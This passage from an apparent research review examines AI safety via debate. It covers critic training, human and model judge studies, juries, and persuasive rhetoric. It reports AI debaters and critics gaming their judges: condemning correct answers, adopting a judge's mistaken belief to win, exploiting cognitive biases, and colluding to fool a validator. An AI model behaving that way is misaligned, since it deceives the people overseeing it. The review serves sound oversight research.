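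This fix depends on a reliable validator. For the biographies, that was a program that compares claims with Wikipedia. Debate is meant for questions where no such check exists for the whole answer. A judge might still be able to check one narrow claim, as in the theoretical protocols, but the critic could then look for narrow claims that the judge gets wrong.

*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts the method to answers about social situations, with a language model as the validator. The critic must quote the phrase it objects to, and another model first checks that the critic's claim comes from that phrase. Without this step, even if the validator's check is narrow, the critic could earn a reward by refuting something the answer never said.

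Other designs drop the contest and reward the critic for helping. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a critic is rewarded only if it identifies a real weakness, the writer follows its advice, and the revision improves that part of the answer. In *Critique-RL*, Xi and colleagues (2026) first train the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones, using rules that check the answers, and then also reward it when its feedback leads to a better revision. They report a gain of about nine points on tasks like those in training and just under six on other tasks.

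A critic trained in this way is no longer rewarded when the judge rejects a correct answer. But someone still has to decide whether a weakness is real and whether a revision is better, and a model making those decisions can be fooled too. If the writer and the critic are both rewarded more when a revision looks improved, both can gain by fooling that model, whereas in a zero-sum game each would gain by exposing the other.

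The evidence is also divided on whether the critic needs training. *RLAC* reports that critics that keep learning work better than fixed ones, and Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with fixed critics did no better than their baseline. But Arcadia Alignment found no significant gain from selecting stronger critiques. A fixed critic would not learn to exploit the judge, but a proposer could learn which errors the critic always misses. Redesigned payoffs can also fail in training. When Guan and Hou trained a one-billion-parameter model on prover-estimator debate, play became uninformative, though the model may have been too weak for the game.

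## Experiments with human judges and with judges whose beliefs are known

Arnesen, Kenton, Wells and their colleagues all trained debaters against language model judges. People might be harder or easier to bluff than these models. Studies with human judges began in 2022, and the first two found that debate did not help.

### The first human studies

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to read long stories, mostly science fiction, and argue for either the correct answer to a question or a plausible wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with up to three short quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer over the other, so they had the same incentive as an AI debater. The judges were 194 online workers, who could look at the story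 for only 90 seconds. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments.

Judges who saw the quotations without the arguments were the most accurate, and judges who saw only the story were the least. The arguments gave no clear benefit. Khan and colleagues later found that a model judge also did better when debaters could quote but not argue.

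Neither writer had seen the other's argument, so Parrish and colleagues thought that rebuttals might help. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. The arguments still made little difference to people's accuracy.

A year later, Michael and colleagues found that longer, interactive debates about the same kind of story made judges more accurate than consultancy did. Their judges could not open the story at all, so they depended on the debaters for everything, whereas a judge who can search the text for 90 seconds already has some of what a debater could offer. The studies also asked different questions. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments helped judges beyond what the story and a few quotations provided, and Michael and colleagues asked whether two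 opposed advisers were better than one who might be defending the wrong answer. Debate could easily be better than a single adviser without adding anything to the story and quotations, so the results don't contradict each other. Khan and colleagues' human judges also did better with debate than with consultancy, and they couldn't see the story either.

### People who already hold a view

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges who already had opinions about the subject, as few people do about a story they have never read. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. They screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. The judges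 said whether a claim was true, went through three rounds in which they could ask questions, and then answered again.

| Judges and format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. They emphasise that debate helped mainstream judges most, but this refers to its lead over consultancy after the discussion, which was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics. The lead was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. The 4.7-point lead among sceptics could be due to chance (the text gives p = 0.2, although a caption gives p < 0.01).

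The sceptics seem to have been better at resisting bad advice. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges changed their minds 60.5% of the time, compared with 39.1% for sceptics. When the judge was wrong and the consultant was right, the two groups changed their minds about equally often (77.5% and 72.1%). Each percentage is based on 40 to 76 sessions, and many sessions came from the same people. In a statistical model that allowed for repeated judgments, the groups did not differ significantly in how much more they gained from debate than from consultancy (p = 0.13).

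Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the result, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, where they heard two advisers, and 0.335 after consultancy, where they heard one. Always saying 50% would therefore have given judges a better score than they got in consultancy, and only a slightly worse one than they got in debate.

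This experiment doesn't show whether debate can undo a belief that leads people to wrong answers, because the two groups started out almost equally accurate. Someone who trusts masks may wrongly reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, and a sceptic may accept it for bad reasons. A stricter test needs questions on which the general belief leads people to the wrong answer.

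### Beliefs that lead to wrong answers

Carro and colleagues wrote such questions for their 2026 study. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes, and wrote a true and a false general statement about each. They then wrote ten narrower questions per topic. For example, the right answer to one question is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably not believe this. Among people assigned to read debates, those with the wrong general belief were initially right on 20% of the narrower questions, compared with 61.7% for those with the right general belief.

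Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended assigned statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The copies did not know what the judge believed. The study had 507 participants in five conditions, and each participant saw only one debate or consultancy. Of these, 92 read a debate and answered the same question before and after it, and 80 discussed the question with a consultant.

Accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests), but did not improve with consultancy. The published percentages also show how many people changed their answers in each direction.

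| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Started wrong and ended right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Started right and ended wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate corrected a slightly smaller share of the mistaken judges than consultancy did, but it misled far fewer of those who started out right. Similarly, in Rahman and colleagues' data, debate and consultancy corrected wrong answers at rates that did not differ significantly at every level of initial confidence, but debate led fewer people to abandon right answers at each level. Among the least confident judges, 11.8% of those who started out right ended up wrong after debate, compared with 40.7% after consultancy.

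In both studies, the second debater helped mostly by protecting people from a persuasive adviser who was wrong. The value of that protection depends on how often a lone adviser would be wrong. Both studies had the lone adviser defend the wrong answer about half of the time, the design that Elasky and colleagues criticise.

The improvement in Carro and colleagues' study is also uncertain. With only 92 people, a final accuracy of 57.6% is compatible with anything from about 48% to 68%, so these judges may have done no better than chance even after the debate. They began below 50% because the questions were designed to mislead many of them, so debates that confused everyone into guessing would have raised accuracy to 50% without teaching anyone anything. Guessing would also have made the judges with the right general belief less accurate, but their accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. This suggests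 that the debates did inform people, although the change was not significant in either group alone.

The comparison with consultancy is uncertain too. The change in accuracy was about 19 points better with debate, with a rough 95% interval of 2 to 36 points calculated from the table. The debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. People also exchanged messages with the consultant but only read the debates, so the formats differed in more than the number of advisers.

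Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. Before the debate, 50.6% had answered the first question correctly, and afterwards 58.4% answered the new one correctly. Carro and colleagues say the benefit appears to carry over to related questions, but the final accuracy was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction, with an interval from 49% to 67%). They base their claim on how close 58.4% is to the 57.6% reached by people who answered the debated question. However, the interval for that difference runs from about 15 points below zero to 13 above it, so it is possible that nothing carried over.

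### When debaters choose a side for the judge

None of these debaters could choose which answer to defend or knew what the human judge believed. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied what models do when they can choose their answer and know what the judge believes.

1. They put 300 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas, to four models. They asked each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's belief.
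2. They reworded the questions and discarded those on which any model's answer was inconsistent, which left 145.
3. For each remaining question, they wrote a description of a judge who would probably disagree with the model. If a model put duty above retribution, for instance, the judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice.
4. They told the model that its goal was to convince this judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend.

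The models tended to take the judge's side. They abandoned their own earlier answers far more often than when the prompt said nothing about the judge (p < 0.0001). None of them had been trained in debate, so telling them about the judge and asking them to win was enough to cause this shift.

The experiment did not test whether the choice helped the models win, because the judge that gave the verdicts was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with instructions to be objective and no persona. With this judge, all four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the experiment also could not measure the accuracy of the verdicts.

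Suppose one debater defends the truth and the other defends a judge's mistaken belief. The debater who agrees with the judge will win more often if debate corrects such judges less than half the time. In Carro and colleagues' human study, mistaken judges ended up right 35% of the time. For mainstream judges in Rahman and colleagues' study, the published figures imply about 43%. A debater who knew that one of these judges was wrong would therefore have won more often by defending the mistake.

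If both debaters reason in this way, they give the same wrong answer and the judge hears no disagreement. Neither gains by being the only one to switch to the true answer, because it would then win less than half of the time. The judge's prior belief therefore makes the original game of Irving and colleagues fail before either debater argues. Assigning sides prevents this, as does requiring a critic to object, though a proposer could still start from the answer the judge finds most agreeable.

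With enough practice, a debater wouldn't need a description of the judge. In the 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues had their judge rule on each question 24 times in debates where neither speaker saw the other's argument for that round. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question went to the same side, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues think the judge's own leanings played a substantial part, though one side of each dilemma may have been easier to defend. A model in training argues before the same judge thousands of times and could learn the judge's leanings from the verdicts.

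Knowing details about the judge may do less harm when the debaters can't choose their answers. Rahman and colleagues tested this with simulated judges, copies of GPT-4o given the age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other details of the study's human participants. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew these details and 77.3% when they didn't. Both debaters had the same information, so the one defending the truth could also adapt its case to the judge. But neither had been trained in a way that would teach it to use a judge's beliefs against them, so the result is little evidence of how debaters with such training would affect judges.

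### Models as substitutes for people

The simulated judges were more accurate than the people they imitated, who were right 70.1% of the time after debate. GPT-4o without a persona was about as accurate as the people, at 69.8%. Rahman and colleagues suggest that judges with personas could help supervise advanced AI.

After debate, though, the judges with personas agreed with their human counterparts on only 66.1% of claims, slightly less than GPT-4o did without a persona (67.9%). Two judges who were right 70% and 78% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree on about 61%. A developer who wants to know how a debate would affect people therefore can't safely rely on a model imitating them, even if the model gives better verdicts.

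Carro and colleagues found a wider range of effects when they showed their 2026 debates to model judges. Most of the stronger models could already answer the questions correctly, so the researchers also ran versions in which they instructed half the judges to hold the right general belief and half the wrong one. The table shows some of the results, and asterisks mark significant changes.

| Judge | Assigned belief | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
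|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 84.9% | 90.4%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 72.3% | 47.5%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Half right, half wrong | 50.3% | 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | Half right, half wrong | 53.8% | 60.9%* |
| GPT-5.2 | Half right, half wrong | 51.5% | 52.5% |

The average for GPT-5.2 with assigned beliefs combines two opposite changes. The debate made judges with the right belief more accurate, but it lowered the accuracy of those with the wrong belief from 16.7% to 5.6%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, the accuracy of judges with the wrong belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

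The model judges had instructions to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the wrong answer may have found the debate unconvincing, or it may have followed the first instruction over the second. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. They also suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. That would explain why the model judges in Khan and colleagues' hidden-story debates improved so much more.

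### Small juries

Voudouris and colleagues had proposed juries as a protection against judge hacking, and Carro and colleagues made some of the first measurements of how juries perform. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. The groups existed only in the analysis, so their members never met.

By majority vote, the groups went from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident members, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = .028) and, at about 19 points, larger than the 13-point gain of the individual members. Majority voting explains some of that difference, because it exaggerates whichever way the individuals lean. A group of three independent judges will be right about 43% of the time if each judge is right 45% of the time, and about 63% of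 the time if each is right 59% of the time. Individuals in the experiments that supplied the groups were about 59% correct after the debate, so the groups did roughly as well as independent voters should.

The makeup of the jury mattered more than the use of a jury. When most members began with the right general belief, debate raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 66.7% to 83.3%. When most began with the wrong one, debate raised it from 19.4% to 41.7%, so the group was still wrong more often than not. A debater that could predict the majority's view would have the same reason to agree with it as to agree with a single mistaken judge.

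Talking to each other did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In a separate condition, small groups discussed the question for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Accuracy among people who discussed the debate with two language models rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could also be due to chance.

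Discussion could make panels of model judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues assembled panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with the right belief and some with the wrong one. Requiring three such judges to reach consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When they didn't have to agree, outnumbered judges with the right belief changed to the wrong answer 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the wrong belief changed to the right answer 17.7% of the time.

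Panels that mixed models and personas did better. In these panels, outnumbered judges moved toward the truth more often than away from it, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Enlarging a panel of copies from three members to seven brought no reliable gain, as one would expect if the copies make the same errors. Because the mixed panels varied both models and personas, it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped.

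These results describe how juries did on average when debaters defended fixed statements and did not try to find a jury's weak points. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not test the worst case that concerned Voudouris and colleagues.

### How a case is presented

Debaters can influence people through presentation without adding evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric intended to exploit a known bias in human judgment. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

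The experimenters kept a manipulated debate for the study only if the rhetoric won over at least one of six model judges and lost none. The 8.6-point figure therefore applies to rhetoric that had already worked on a model, and unselected rhetoric might have less effect. The study was also too small to show an effect for any single type of rhetoric.

Of the 88 judges who correctly identified which side used the rhetoric, 48% ruled for that side, compared with 63% of the other judges. Noticing the rhetoric may help people resist it. But the experimenters asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may be more willing to call a case biased once they have rejected it.

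The rhetoric worked for either side, so it could help a true case as well as a false one. If both debaters used it equally well, the effects might cancel out, but the experiment did not test this. In self-play, both debaters would have the same chance to learn such rhetoric. Even if neither gained an advantage, the judge would have to find the evidence among more distractions.

People were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Speaking order may have little to do with this, because the experimenters used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each. The two stories in which the truthful side went first may have been easier. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, a model judge favoured the second speaker when that speaker could answer the first within the same round.

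### Debaters without training

None of the human judges in these experiments saw debaters that had been trained to win. Parrish and colleagues paid human writers for each judge they convinced, while Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues prompted ordinary commercial models. Khan and colleagues came closest, by using best-of-16 selection. The evidence about trained debaters comes from experiments with model judges.

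This gap matters because debate's main benefit to people was protection from bad advice, and training could strengthen or weaken that protection. The honest debater might get better at exposing a false case, but its opponent might learn to make a true case look false, as the critics trained by Wells and colleagues did when they condemned every solution. Rewarding debaters for winning could also weaken the reluctance to lie that may have helped the honest side in Khan and colleagues' debates.

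In a direct test, researchers would show people debates from early and late in a training run, ask for their answers before and after each debate, and count separately those who switched to the right answer and those who switched to the wrong one. This would require far more people than the existing studies had. In Carro and colleagues' debate condition, 11% of the judges who started out right ended up wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 21%, researchers would need about 190 judges who start out right for each stage of training. If only 41% of people start out right, as in that study, they would have to recruit about 460 people per stage.
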